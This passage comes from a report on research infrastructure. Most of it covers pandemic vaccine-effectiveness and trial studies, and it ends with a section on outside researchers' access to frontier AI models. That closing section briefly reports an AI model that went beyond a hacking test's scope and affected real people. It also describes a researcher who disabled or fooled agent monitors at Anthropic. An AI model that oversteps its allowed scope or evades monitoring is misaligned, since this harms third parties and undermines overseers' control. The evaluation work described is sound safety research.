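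Dagan and colleagues also tested their method on the days before the vaccine could work. In Pfizer's trial, the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups began to diverge about 12 days after the first dose, so any earlier difference in the Israeli data would have to come from differences between the people. OHDSI's negative control outcomes use the same idea, but with an unrelated illness instead of a period of time. Just before day 12, the matched groups had similar rates of illness. When the team matched only on age and sex, the groups diverged earlier and further, so the additional matching had removed a bias.

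The paper came out on 24 February 2021, 66 days after Israel's first vaccinations. On 29 January, 40 days after the first vaccinations, researchers at another Israeli health organisation had already posted an estimate that one dose was 51% effective against infection. They compared vaccinated people's infections in days 13 to 24 after the dose with those in the first 12 days. This method is quick but gives a wrong answer if the epidemic grows or shrinks between the two periods.

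### Scotland: a hibernated influenza study

Scotland's study began in response to the failures of 2009. The first British estimate of how well the H1N1 vaccine worked came out in July 2010, four months after Scotland's last case of the season. A fuller Scottish analysis, *Effectiveness of H1N1 vaccine*, put protection against confirmed influenza at 77%, but the confidence interval ran from 2% to 95%.

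In 2013 the NIHR funded a team to prepare better for the next influenza pandemic. NIHR's *Early estimation of pandemic influenza Antiviral and Vaccine Effectiveness (EAVE)* (2013) describes a plan to link the records of 300,000 patients at 40 general practices to laboratory tests, hospital stays and deaths, and to publish first results in the third month of a pandemic. The team expected to put EAVE into hibernation in 2014, according to its entry in the ISRCTN study register.

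It took longer than that. Simpson, Lone and colleagues (2015), in a report with the same title as the plan, say that ethics and governance approvals took a year. The official responsible for patient confidentiality then asked for the study's stored blood samples to be accredited as a tissue bank, which delayed their collection by another year. Meanwhile the laboratories had automated their sample handling, so the team had to pay someone to visit them and find the samples by hand. While the study was in hibernation, the company that extracted the practices' data was to keep checking that its software worked, and the privacy arrangements needed review every three years.

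In 2020 the team expanded the study to the whole country and renamed it EAVE II. *Early Pandemic Evaluation and Enhanced Surveillance of COVID-19 (EAVE II)* (Simpson, Robertson and colleagues, 2020) describes the plan to cover all 5.4 million people registered with a general practice. The team would link their records through the Community Health Index number, which Scotland's health service uses for every patient contact.

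The expansion was essential because the main result was based on 30 hospital admissions among people vaccinated four weeks earlier, and a sample of 300,000 would have included about two of them.

Vasileiou, Simpson and colleagues (2021), in *Interim findings from first-dose mass COVID-19 vaccination roll-out*, compared 1,331,993 vaccinated adults with the rest of the adult population. They used regression, rather than pairing people, to adjust for age, sex, deprivation, illnesses, earlier COVID-19 tests and calendar week, and gave more weight to people whose vaccination status was unusual for someone with their characteristics. In days 28 to 34 after a single dose, effectiveness against hospital admission was 91% for Pfizer's vaccine (confidence interval 85% to 94%) and 88% for AstraZeneca's (75% to 94%). Among people aged 80 or over, it was 83% (72% to 89%), pooled across the two vaccines.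 Britain needed these estimates to judge its decision to delay second doses, but they covered only the first few weeks of the delay.

The team announced its first estimates on 22 February 2021, 76 days after vaccination began, and *The Lancet* published the paper on 1 May. The early estimates were 85% for Pfizer and 94% for AstraZeneca, according to *COVID‐19: vaccine's progress*, but in the paper Pfizer's estimate was the higher of the two. Vasileiou and colleagues warned against comparing the two vaccines, because doctors had given them to different kinds of people.

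It is hard to say how much hibernation helped. Clalit's team was ten days faster, apparently without a dormant protocol, and the Scottish team had nine months between the start of the pandemic and the first vaccination. But if the approvals had again taken a year, a new team starting in March 2020 would have got them three months after vaccination began. The 2021 paper gives the same ethics reference number as the original study, so the Scottish team seems to have amended its old approval. The team also had the software, the statistical methods and colleagues who had worked together on influenza. For a new team, emergency review might have made up for not having an old approval to amend, but probably not for lacking the rest.

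### Protection that appeared too early

The Scottish data failed the test that the Israeli data had largely passed.

| Days after first dose | Apparent effectiveness against hospital admission | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 75% | 71–79 |
| 7–13 | 54% | 48–59 |
| 14–20 | 67% | 61–72 |
| 21–27 | 76% | 70–81 |
| 28–34 | 89% | 83–92 |
| 35–41 | 78% | 68–85 |
| 42 or more | 74% | 65–81 |

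A vaccine cannot prevent three-quarters of hospital admissions in its first week, so an apparent reduction of that size must have had other causes. Vasileiou and colleagues think the main one was how Scotland ran its vaccination appointments. Staff told people to postpone vaccination if they had recently had symptoms or a positive test, or were isolating, so those who turned up were unlikely to be about to enter hospital with COVID-19. They also got repeated advice on avoiding infection.

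This is a temporary form of **healthy-vaccinee bias**, the error that arises when healthier people are more likely to get vaccinated. The lasting form can be just as large. For example, a useless vaccine might be offered to 10,000 old people, of whom 1,000 are frail and have a 5% risk of hospital admission, while the others have a 0.5% risk. If 20% of the frail people and 80% of the others get vaccinated, the admission rate will be 0.62% among the vaccinated and 1.88% among the unvaccinated, so the vaccine will seem 67% effective. Comparing frail people only with other frail people removes the error, but the records have to show who is frail. The Scottish team had no records of who lived in a nursing home or needed help at home, so it used dementia as a rough substitute.

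As a check, the team reran the analysis as if everyone had been vaccinated two months earlier, and found no difference between the groups. This is good evidence against a large lasting bias, because most people who were frail in February had also been frail in December. The check reveals little about temporary bias, since nobody had screened these people for symptoms in December.

The temporary bias should fade in the weeks after the appointment. In the second week, when the vaccine was doing little, vaccinated people had 0.46 times the expected admissions. If the bias was still that strong in the fifth week, the ratio of 0.11 found then would correspond to a true ratio of about 0.24, or an effectiveness of 76%. With no remaining bias, effectiveness would be 89%, so the true figure was probably between 76% and 89%. The later weeks in the table and Public Health England's separate estimate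 of about 80% both suggest the lower part of that range. Vasileiou and colleagues chose days 28 to 34 as their main result, which happened to be the highest figure in the table.

England's age limits gave researchers another way to deal with the problem. In *Effects of BNT162b2 mRNA vaccine on COVID-19 infection and hospitalisation*, Mason, Whitston and colleagues (2021) matched 170,226 people aged 80 to 83 who had their first dose in mid-December 2020 with people aged 76 to 79 who were not yet eligible. The younger group were unvaccinated because of their age rather than refusal or illness, which made the comparison fairer, although some of them would later refuse the vaccine.

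### Rare harms and the Nordic registers

In March 2021 Norway, Finland and Denmark suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine, a month after they had started using it. Doctors had given the first warning when they reported patients with an unusual combination of blood clots and low platelet counts. Researchers then used linked records to find out whether the vaccine was to blame and how often it did harm. The Nordic study *Analysis of Thromboembolic and Thrombocytopenic Events After the AZD1222, BNT162b2, and MRNA-1273* confirmed higher rates of clots in the veins of the brain and of low platelets after AstraZeneca's vaccine, and found no consistent pattern after Pfizer's or Moderna's.

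In Scotland, the EAVE II team studied the same question in *First-dose ChAdOx1 and BNT162b2 COVID-19 vaccines and thrombocytopenic, thromboembolic and hemorrhagic events*. The team first compared patients who had these events with similar people who had not, and then ran a self-controlled case series, as OHDSI had done for hydroxychloroquine.

| Event in the four weeks after AstraZeneca's vaccine | Rate ratio, compared with other people | Rate ratio, same person at other times |
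|---|---|---|
| A platelet disorder called ITP | 5.77 (2.41–13.83) | 1.98 (1.29–3.02) |
| Clots in arteries | 1.22 (1.12–1.34) | 0.97 (0.93–1.02) |
| Bleeding | 1.48 (1.12–1.96) | 0.95 (0.82–1.11) |

The increased risk of ITP was still present with the second method, though it was much smaller. The other two increases disappeared, which suggests they came from differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated people. The team estimated about 1.1 extra cases of ITP per 100,000 doses.

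The largest Nordic study examined myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. *SARS-CoV-2 Vaccination and Myocarditis in a Nordic Cohort Study* (Karlstad, Hovi and colleagues, 2022) covered 23 million residents of Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. Researchers in each country used personal identity numbers to link vaccinations to hospital diagnoses. They compared the rate of myocarditis in the four weeks after a dose with the rate among unvaccinated people, then pooled the national results.

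The risk of myocarditis was highest in men aged 16 to 24 after their second dose. *COVID-19 Vaccines and Myocarditis* reports 4 to 7 extra cases per 100,000 people in this group with Pfizer's vaccine and 9 to 28 with Moderna's. These 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, so a country with enough of both vaccines had a good reason to give young men Pfizer's. Clalit's researchers had found 1 to 5 extra cases per 100,000 in people of all ages given Pfizer's vaccine (*Safety of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine*).

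Doctors who have heard of a side effect may look harder for it in vaccinated patients. Swedish researchers therefore checked the hospital diagnoses of vaccinated patients and of a random sample of unvaccinated ones (*Validation of myocarditis diagnoses in the Swedish patient register*).

The Nordic paper appeared in April 2022, almost 16 months after the first vaccinations in those countries, although a study of Denmark alone appeared earlier. Part of the wait was unavoidable, because young men were among the last to get the vaccine and researchers cannot measure a rare harm until enough people have been vaccinated.

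### Testing behaviour and the test-negative design

Vaccinated people may feel safe and not get tested for a cough. Their infections then go unrecorded, and the vaccine looks better than it is. The vaccine can also look worse than it is, for example if hospitals test their vaccinated staff every week. These errors matter most for mild illness, because hospitals tested nearly everyone they admitted.

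The **test-negative design** deals with this by including only people who had symptoms and took a test. Researchers compare the odds of vaccination (the number vaccinated divided by the number not vaccinated) in those who tested positive with the odds in those who tested negative. Slides from the US drug regulator, the FDA, give the formula for vaccine effectiveness as one minus the ratio of the two odds.

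In a hypothetical example, equal numbers of people are vaccinated and unvaccinated, and the vaccine halves infections. All unvaccinated people with symptoms get tested, but only half of vaccinated people with symptoms do.

| | Unvaccinated | Vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Ill with COVID-19 | 100 | 50 |
| Ill with something similar | 200 | 200 |
| Tested positive | 100 | 25 |
| Tested negative | 200 | 100 |

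A study that counted only positive tests would find 25 among vaccinated people and 100 among unvaccinated people, and would report an effectiveness of 75%. The test-negative design instead compares the odds of vaccination, which are 25/100 among people who test positive and 100/200 among those who test negative. The ratio of these odds is 0.5, which gives the correct effectiveness of 50%. This works only if vaccinated people skip tests equally often whichever illness they have, and if the vaccine does not prevent the other illnesses.

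The design does not remove other biases. *Effectiveness of Non-Adjuvanted Pandemic Influenza A Vaccines for Preventing Pandemic Influenza*, an American study of the 2009 pandemic, found that 15 of 1,011 patients with H1N1 were vaccinated, compared with 1,042 of 5,746 patients who tested negative. The formula gives an effectiveness of 93%, but adjusting for the timing of the illness, age and other factors lowered the estimate to 56%, with a confidence interval from 23% to 75%. Timing was probably the main reason for the drop, because most people with H1N1 fell ill in the autumn, before many Americans could get the vaccine, while patients with other infections kept arriving until spring.

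Researchers who have records for everyone can use both approaches, as the EAVE II team did for a subtype of the Delta variant in *COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness against symptomatic SARS-CoV-2 infection and severe COVID-19 outcomes*.

### The United States

The United States has no single health ID number that covers everyone. Hospitals, insurers, pharmacies and states keep separate records, so a hospital may not know that a pharmacy vaccinated a patient. For the 2009 study, researchers at four institutions had to recruit 6,757 patients, ask each for consent and test them. They published their results in August 2011, 13 months after the first British estimate.

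The United States was much faster in 2021 but still behind Israel and Scotland. It began vaccinating on 14 December 2020. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its first estimates of vaccine effectiveness in late March, from nearly 4,000 health workers and other frontline staff who took a test every week. Its first estimate for hospital admission among older people followed on 28 April, 135 days after vaccination began. That study used the test-negative design with 417 patients at 24 hospitals, and estimated that two doses were 94% effective, with a confidence interval from 49% to 99%. The estimate was about as precise as Clalit's for hospital admission, but it came nine weeks later, and 417 patients were too few to give precise estimates for smaller groups.

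The CDC now uses VISION, a network of health systems that share electronic records. To evaluate the 2025–26 vaccine, the CDC used records from 253 emergency departments and urgent care clinics and 179 hospitals in seven states, according to Drug Topics (2026). The vaccine was 50% effective against emergency department and urgent care visits and 55% effective against hospital admission.

Those results were ready by March 2026, but the CDC's acting director, Jay Bhattacharya, stopped the agency's journal from publishing them. He wrote that the test-negative design has "well-known limitations" (PhillyVoice, 2026). It does, and the 2009 figures show how much can depend on the adjustments. But the journal had recently published an influenza study that used the same design, according to CIDRAP's *CDC blocks publication of report showing COVID vaccine efficacy*, and he gave no good reason to treat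 this one differently. The study came out elsewhere by late June, after one official had been able to delay it by three months even though the data and the network were ready.

### Can only small or centralised countries do this?

Large countries can link their health records too. *Association of COVID-19 vaccines ChAdOx1 and BNT162b2 with major venous, arterial* used linked records of 46 million adults in England to study clots after vaccination. Rare harms are harder to study in a small population. At Scotland's rate of ITP, a million doses would produce about 11 extra cases. The Nordic researchers pooled data from four countries to study myocarditis in young men.

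The point about centralisation is stronger, since England, Scotland and the Nordic countries all have national health services or registers. But Clalit, one of four Israeli health organisations, produced the most convincing of these studies with records of about half the population. It could do this because it tracked its members' vaccinations and their care both in and out of hospital. Some large American health systems also insure their patients and run their own hospitals, so they could do similar studies of their own members, though not of the whole country.

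A government would struggle to create such records during an epidemic. Clalit's records go back more than 20 years, and Scotland's health service has had to use the patient number in all its communications since 2006. The original EAVE team still needed a year to get permission to use that number for 300,000 people.

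## 2021 to 2026: keeping research infrastructure alive between emergencies

Research arrangements that took years to build can fail within a few years without an emergency. Trained nurses take other jobs, politicians lose interest, and hospital contracts and ethics approvals expire. An update to a hospital's record software can break a program that worked the year before, and a data supplier can stop sending files when its agreement lapses.

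Even a trial that is still recruiting needs maintenance. RECOVERY now tests treatments for influenza, including the antiviral baloxavir. In December 2024 the trial's supply of baloxavir was about to run out, according to RECOVERY's *Information for site staff in the UK* (2026), and the team had to get approval for a new supply with different packs and labels. In November 2025, with influenza spreading unusually early, the team asked each hospital to stock 30 boxes, alert its doctors and check that it had enough staff to screen every admission. The team of a dormant trial might not have discovered the shortage until it tried to start.

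### Waiting or staying busy

Funders can pay a team to keep a dormant study ready and rehearse its activation, as the NIHR did with its influenza studies. Or they can pay for a network that studies ordinary illnesses and switches to a new disease in an emergency.

The dormant study is cheaper because it needs only a few part-time staff and no patients. It is also the only choice for a disease like Ebola, which leaves no patients to study between outbreaks. But its team can't be sure everything works until the study is activated. A busy network tests its contracts, software and staff with every patient it enrols, and produces results even in years without an emergency. But it costs more, and somebody must have the authority to stop its ordinary work when an emergency comes.

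Both kinds survive from 2020. Britain's ISARIC protocol is still open, and Birmingham Community Healthcare's *Clinical Characterisation Protocol for Severe Emerging Infection* gives July 2027 as the planned end of recruitment there. The 2014 version covered only named infections, but the investigators have since extended it to any other pathogen of public health interest "as yet unspecified". The international consortium behind the protocol has up to £16.5 million over five years from Wellcome, the British government and the Gates Foundation, according to ISARIC's *Up to £16.5 million awarded to global consortium to overcome obstacles*.

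RECOVERY and REMAP-CAP have kept running by studying influenza and other pneumonia. RECOVERY's public funding ran from March 2020 to March 2024, after several extensions. Researchers whose award has ended can compete for a new one, according to a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control*. Flu Lab, a funder of influenza research, pays for the influenza comparisons, according to RECOVERY. REMAP-CAP also depends on separate grants. One of them gives its New Zealand branch 5 million dollars over five years, as reported in Scoop's *Health Research Council Grant Fuels Landmark Study To Transform Treatment Of Pneumonia*.

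RECOVERY now recruits far more slowly than in 2020, when it enrolled 10,000 people in two months. It added influenza and other pneumonia in 2023. By 11 May 2026, its influenza comparisons had 1,361 patients for baloxavir, 458 for oseltamivir (Tamiflu) and 571 for dexamethasone, and its comparison of dexamethasone in other pneumonia had 1,930, according to a letter from its data monitoring committee (RECOVERY, 2026). The trial has kept its design and many of its hospitals, but the government no longer tells every hospital to prioritise it.

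Research between emergencies has still been worth doing. In 2026 REMAP-CAP reported that critically ill influenza patients who received oseltamivir died more often than those who received no antiviral. RECOVERY's monitoring committee reviewed the finding and kept such patients in its own comparison. The RECOVERY team thinks major harm is possible but would be very surprising after decades of use. So doctors still lack the answer about oseltamivir that they needed in 2009, although trials could have enrolled influenza patients every winter since then.

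### OpenSAFELY after the emergency

OpenSAFELY has changed from an emergency service into a general one. Since June 2025 it has had a second legal basis, a set of ministerial directions that cover diseases other than COVID-19. *Summary of NHS OpenSAFELY data analytics service pilot directions 2025* (Gray, 2025) lists the permitted purposes as research, health surveillance, clinical audit and the evaluation of services. The health department, NHS England and a committee of family doctors must all agree to each project for public health or for policy and planning. The directions expire on 31 March 2027 unless the health secretary extends them.

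A team could now study a new virus on OpenSAFELY without waiting for emergency notices, which was impossible in 2019. But the ordinary application route is slow. The first round opened in February 2026 and closed on 30 April, and NHS England promised decisions by 31 May, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026). Each project pays £25,000 for an annual licence, according to OpenSAFELY's *Onboarding new users*. Family doctors can now choose whether to share data, whereas the 2020 notices compelled them to. By January 2026 more than 80% of practices had agreed to switch the service on, according to oversight board notes published by OpenSAFELY (2026).

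OpenSAFELY's funding has improved. Wellcome has given £17 million over seven years from 2025, including £7 million for mental health research (the Bennett Institute's *Game-changing new funding from Wellcome for OpenSAFELY and mental health data* (2025)). The Bennett Institute writes that all the earlier money for its tools and services came through "bespoke, unconventional arrangements", and it asks funders to hold open competitions for such work. NHS England's contract for the service was due to expire in November 2026. In January the board heard that officials were hurrying the renewal to avoid a gap.

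### Outbreaks since 2022

Several later outbreaks have tested what people learned from COVID-19. The table shows the number of days from a country's declaration of an outbreak to a trial's first participant.

| Outbreak | Trial | Days | In place beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marburg virus, Rwanda, 2024 | PARTNERS (treatment) | 21 at most | Core protocol |
| Sudan virus, Uganda, 2025 | Ring vaccination | 4 | Protocol, and doses in the country |
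| Bundibugyo virus, Congo, 2026 | PARTNERS (treatment) | 48 | Core protocol, partners, one earlier use |
| The same | EBO-PEP (prevention after exposure) | 62 | Master protocol, a year of preparation |
| The same | Tumaini (ring vaccination) | 161 | A stockpiled vaccine for a related virus |

The mpox epidemic of 2022 came before most of these preparations were in place. The drug tecovirimat was available because the United States had stockpiled it against smallpox, but no treatment trial was ready to start. Oxford's PLATINUM trial opened in August 2022, a month after WHO declared an international emergency, when British cases were already falling. Another trial, PALM007, opened that October in Congo, where mpox is endemic, through the partnership that had tested Ebola drugs there. It enrolled 597 people, and its results in 2024 showed that tecovirimat did not make lesions heal any sooner.

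Uganda's 2025 trial was the fastest to start. It began on 3 February, four days after the country declared the outbreak on 30 January. IAVI, a non-profit vaccine developer, had supplied the candidate vaccine, according to a press release carried by AM 590 The Answer. The outbreak ended after 14 confirmed and probable cases, too few to show whether the vaccine worked. Supporters of preparedness are right to praise the quick start, but a trial in a small outbreak may yield no answer unless the same protocol continues in the next one.

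Britain's observational study had a similar test in May 2026, when Andes hantavirus, which can spread between people, broke out on the cruise ship MV Hondius. Investigators activated the ISARIC protocol within days and recruited 33 patients and contacts, 26 of them at one quarantine site, according to The Pandemic Institute's *The need for speed* (2026). The University of Glasgow's *UK launches a study of Andes hantavirus* (2026) announced the study on 21 May. Investigators planning an international study of the same virus had to write their protocol during the outbreak, and version 1.1, *Longitudinal Observational Study of the Natural History of Andes Virus Infection* (2026), is dated 28 May. By mid-June investigators in 21 countries had begun using it, according to WHO's *Twenty-one countries launch coordinated Andes virus research initiative following hantavirus outbreak* (2026). Having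 an approved protocol gained Britain perhaps one to three weeks, the period when any infections among the exposed people already in quarantine would have begun.

### The Bundibugyo epidemic

The hardest test began on 15 May 2026, when Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the Ebola virus with no approved vaccine or treatment. The outbreak became the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record. By 20 October the country had counted 9,704 confirmed cases and 4,687 deaths, according to Xinhua's *Major Ebola vaccine trial begins in DR Congo as outbreak continues* (2026).

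WHO and its partners finished the core protocol of the PARTNERS trial at a workshop in Kampala in February 2024. It covers the whole virus family that includes Ebola and leaves the drugs, the country and the specific virus to annexes. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's progress report *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75* (2026) describes how the team used the protocol in Rwanda in autumn 2024, then wrote and approved annexes for Congo, Uganda and Bundibugyo virus in 2026. Wellcome and two British public funders had paid to set up the partnership before any outbreak, according to the University of Oxford's *Patient enrolment begins in PARTNERS trial to identify the first effective treatments* (2026).

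In PARTNERS, one random draw decides whether a patient gets MBP134, an antibody drug, and a second decides whether the same patient gets remdesivir. A quarter of patients get both drugs, a quarter get neither, and every patient counts towards both comparisons. Unlike PALM, this trial can show whether a drug is better than standard care alone. The team wants to enroll 700 to 1,000 patients. According to the table at the start of this report, 712 are enough to detect a one-quarter cut in deaths if 40% of untreated patients die.

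The first patient joined on 2 July, 48 days after the declaration, compared with 111 days for PALM in 2018. Part of the improvement probably came from PALM, since the same Congolese institute led both trials. But the epidemic was growing much faster this time. Congo had confirmed 1,406 cases by 30 June, according to Health Policy Watch's *Ebola Antiviral Trial Begins at Secret Facility Amid Attacks on Treatment Centres*.

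Enrolment then became the bigger problem. PARTNERS took its 200th patient 14 weeks after the declaration, a record for an Ebola treatment trial, according to IPPS's *100 Days Mission clock · Bundibugyo ebolavirus* (2026). But ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) gives 5,514 confirmed cases by 22 August, about 4,100 of them after the trial opened. PARTNERS had enrolled roughly one in 20 of those 4,100. At the start of August it was running at only two treatment units, and a protocol written in Kampala could not prevent attacks on treatment centres, one of them over the burial of somebody who had died of Ebola.

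EBO-PEP, which tests whether the antiviral pill obeldesivir protects people just exposed to Ebola, shows the same pattern. It enrolled its first participant on 16 July with a target of nearly 1,000, but had only a little over 250 by 3 October, according to ABC News' *Inside the study for a remedy to fight Congo's deadliest Ebola outbreak* (2026). The trial also started without enough money to finish.

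The vaccine trial took more than three times as long to open as PARTNERS. Its first vaccine was Ervebo, the licensed Ebola vaccine that grew out of the Guinea ring trial, so the lack of a tested Bundibugyo vaccine does not explain the delay. In May, WHO's advisers declined to give Ervebo priority for a trial. They changed their minds on 31 July, after new data suggested that it might also protect against Bundibugyo virus. Tumaini vaccinated its first participant on 23 October.

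So 77 of the 161 days passed before the decision and 84 after it. On 25 August, with the first Ervebo shipment already in Congo, the trial's backers were still writing the protocol and assembling the team, according to *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. The trial, Tumaini, offers vaccines to the contacts of confirmed cases, as earlier trials did in Guinea and Uganda, and can add other vaccines later, according to Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026). A ring protocol of this kind, approved in advance for any Ebola-like virus, could have saved most of the 84 days. Researchers could also have studied, in any year between emergencies, whether Ervebo recipients have antibodies against related viruses, which might have shortened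 the other 77.

Manufacturing was much better prepared. The Serum Institute of India made trial doses of a new Oxford vaccine within two weeks of receiving the materials, with a process it already used for other diseases, and the first volunteer in Oxford received a dose on 24 July. Laboratory preparations helped less. CEPI's network had tests, reagents and samples from survivors of earlier outbreaks, but it lost time because nobody had settled the agreements for moving samples across borders.

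### When readiness pays

Keeping a system ready is worth the money if

chance of an emergency in a year × value of the earlier answers > yearly cost

Suppose Britain can keep a trial network ready for £5 million a year. That is more than ISARIC's international grant provides (up to £3.3 million a year) and about twice Wellcome's yearly support for OpenSAFELY. Suppose also that:

- an emergency on the scale of COVID-19 comes once in 50 years, a chance of 2% a year;
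- the network gets its answer three weeks sooner than an improvised trial would;
- there is a one-in-four chance that some existing drug works as well as dexamethasone did;
- 18,000 people a week are entering hospital at the time, so a drug that cuts deaths from 25.7% to 22.9% saves about 500 lives a week;
- preventing a death is worth £2 million, roughly what British officials use to judge safety measures.

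Under these assumptions, the earlier answer is worth 3 × 500 × £2 million × ¼, or £750 million. Two percent of that is £15 million a year, three times the cost. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Benefit per year | Worth £5 million? |
|---|---|---|
| None | £15 million | Yes |
| An emergency comes once in 200 years | £3.8 million | No |
| The improvised trial is only half a week slower | £2.5 million | No |
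| The answer comes late in the wave and saves 65 lives a week | £2 million | No |
| The system has decayed and works only half the time | £7.5 million | Yes |
| The network's ordinary research is worth £4 million a year | £19 million | Yes |

The figure of 65 lives a week comes from Knowlson and Torgerson's estimate for the month after the dexamethasone announcement. Their model leaves out second waves, other treatments and the economic cost of a longer epidemic, all of which would raise the benefit.

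Both remedies do well here. A dormant protocol that costs £500,000 a year passes in every row if it gains the same time. So does a £5 million network whose ordinary research is worth £4 million, because its benefit in an emergency only has to cover the remaining £1 million. An expensive network that sits idle between emergencies is much harder to defend.

The result depends heavily on the number of weeks gained, which nobody has measured well. RECOVERY had no dormant protocol, yet it enrolled its first patient 15 days after its leaders met and decided to open a trial, and they spent only part of that time on the protocol. Preparing another treatment trial in Britain may therefore save little time. In Congo the difference between PALM and PARTNERS was nine weeks, though not all of that was due to the protocol. If the gain is larger where institutions find it harder to improvise, international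 funders should spend more of their preparedness money there.

### Why funders pay too little

Most of the benefit goes to people outside the country that pays. NHS England estimated that only about one in 45 of the lives dexamethasone saved in its first months of use were in Britain, so a minister who counted only British lives would have counted about 2% of the value. Including foreign lives in the same proportion would raise the £15 million in the first row to about £680 million.

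CEPI estimates that COVID-19 caused 15 million excess deaths and $13.8 trillion in lost output. If the chance of a repeat is 2% a year, a programme that cut the economic loss by a thousandth would be worth about $276 million a year to the world, even if it prevented no deaths. That benefit would be spread across many countries, so no single government would receive all of it.

Timing also makes this infrastructure hard to fund. A health minister pays this year for something that a successor may use in 20 years, or never, and years without an emergency look the same whether the system works or not. Research grants mostly reward new findings, and keeping contracts and software current produces none. Funders also know that money will appear once people are frightened, as it did in March 2020. Emergency money can pay for drugs and staff time, but it can't recover the weeks already lost.

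Funding can fall short even during an emergency. African and WHO officials asked for $518 million for the first six months of the Bundibugyo response, and by 24 August 2026 donors had paid out $333.2 million. CEPI was still seeking $128 million for its vaccines and warned in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* that late-stage trials would be delayed without the money.

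Funding for epidemic research has generally fallen since 2025. The United States withdrew foreign research aid, and in July 2025 the members of GloPID-R, an alliance of research funders, met to discuss the effect of the cuts on epidemic research. They then formed a working group to map the gaps, as the alliance's *Responding to emerging research gaps by redefining shared priorities* describes. Some money has come back in other forms. In March 2026, the NIHR, the British foreign ministry and Wellcome announced a joint programme of infectious disease trials in Africa and Asia (Kartal Allen, 2026, *UK health authorities join forces to champion foreign infectious disease trials*). In June, the US State Department gave CEPI $50 million for Bundibugyo virus.

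The UK government has promised about £1 billion for health protection in the current spending period and £250 million during this Parliament for a biosecurity centre in Essex, which is not due to be fully open until 2038. A network of British health protection research units has £5.3 million for 2026 to 2030, part of it for pandemic preparedness, according to the HPRU in Emerging and Zoonotic Infections. The £606 million a year that the NIHR spends on research facilities and staff for all diseases may be the most useful, because it pays for the kind of workforce that RECOVERY borrowed in 2020 and keeps those people working between emergencies.

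IPPS, which tracked how quickly tests, drugs and vaccines arrived during the Bundibugyo epidemic, closes at the end of February 2027. As of August 2026, it had not announced who would take over the tracking.

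## 2022 to 2026: outside researchers' access to frontier AI models

Researchers studying COVID-19 got their data from hospitals, family doctors and insurers, most of whom also wanted the answers. Researchers who study advanced AI are in a weaker position because the company that built a model holds nearly all the evidence about how it behaves, and may lose customers or its lead over rivals if somebody publishes that evidence. Outside researchers can write a study plan and raise money without the company's help, but they need its permission and data.

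Outside researchers mostly want to study frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. These models increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves, for instance by writing and running programs. Before acting or answering, a model usually writes out its reasoning as text, called its chain of thought.

### What each kind of access can show

The table lists the main kinds of access, roughly in order of how much the company has to reveal. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. A model's weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine what the model does.

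| Access | What researchers can learn | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Querying a public model | How the product treats ordinary users | What it could do without its safeguards |
| Querying a model without safeguards | How much harm it could do if somebody got round them | How well the safeguards work |
| Fine-tuning | Whether a little training brings out hidden abilities or undoes safety training | Why the original model behaves as it does |
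| Reading chains of thought | What reasons the model wrote down before it acted | Whether those were the real reasons |
| Inspecting weights | Which internal patterns accompany a behaviour | How often the behaviour occurs in real use |
| Reading internal logs and training data | What the model has done at work, and whether training rewarded it | What the company's staff knew and why they made their choices |
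| Interviewing staff | How the company reached its decisions | Anything the staff don't know or won't tell |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had the second kind of access when it tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on hacking tasks with the model's usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A test with the safeguards on could easily have missed this behaviour.

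Tests of any kind are bad at finding rare behaviour. If an agent does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, a researcher who runs 100 tests has about a 1% chance of seeing it, and needs about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance. At that rate, a company's logs of a million real tasks should contain about 100 cases. Collecting logs for an outsider can also help a company find incidents itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while assembling records for an outside evaluator, the company found a security incident that its own search had missed.

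Outside researchers can answer some questions only by working inside the company. In early 2026 a researcher from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors its agents for severe misbehaviour. Playing a misbehaving AI, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR (2026) adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and concludes that they would be very hard for current models to beat. The researcher could not have discovered the weakness, or why it mattered less than it seemed, by querying the public product.

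### Structured access and the safe harbour

For years, AI researchers commonly published their models for anyone to download. In *Structured access* (2022), Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, argued for an option between publishing a model and keeping it secret. Under structured access, the developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets people use it on agreed conditions. The developer can watch for misuse and cut off a user, whereas it cannot recall a model it has made public.

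The large American companies already sold access to their best models this way. But their terms of use usually forbade trying to get round a model's safeguards, which researchers often have to do when looking for dangerous behaviour. Researchers feared a company would close their accounts or sue them. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked companies to promise not to do either to anyone who tested models in good faith and reported flaws responsibly. That October, US copyright officials rejected a related request to exempt such research from the law against breaking software protections, partly because they thought the companies' terms were the bigger obstacle.

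A safe harbour would protect anyone who tests a public model, but it wouldn't give them more access than the public has. The companies have since given much deeper access to a few organisations that they choose.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has had more access to frontier AI models than most outside researchers. It became a separate organisation at the end of 2023 and studies whether AI developers might lose control of their agents.

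In 2025, METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports using existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). In 2026, it reviewed a section of another Anthropic report, on the risk of AI automating AI research. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and a draft of the company's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

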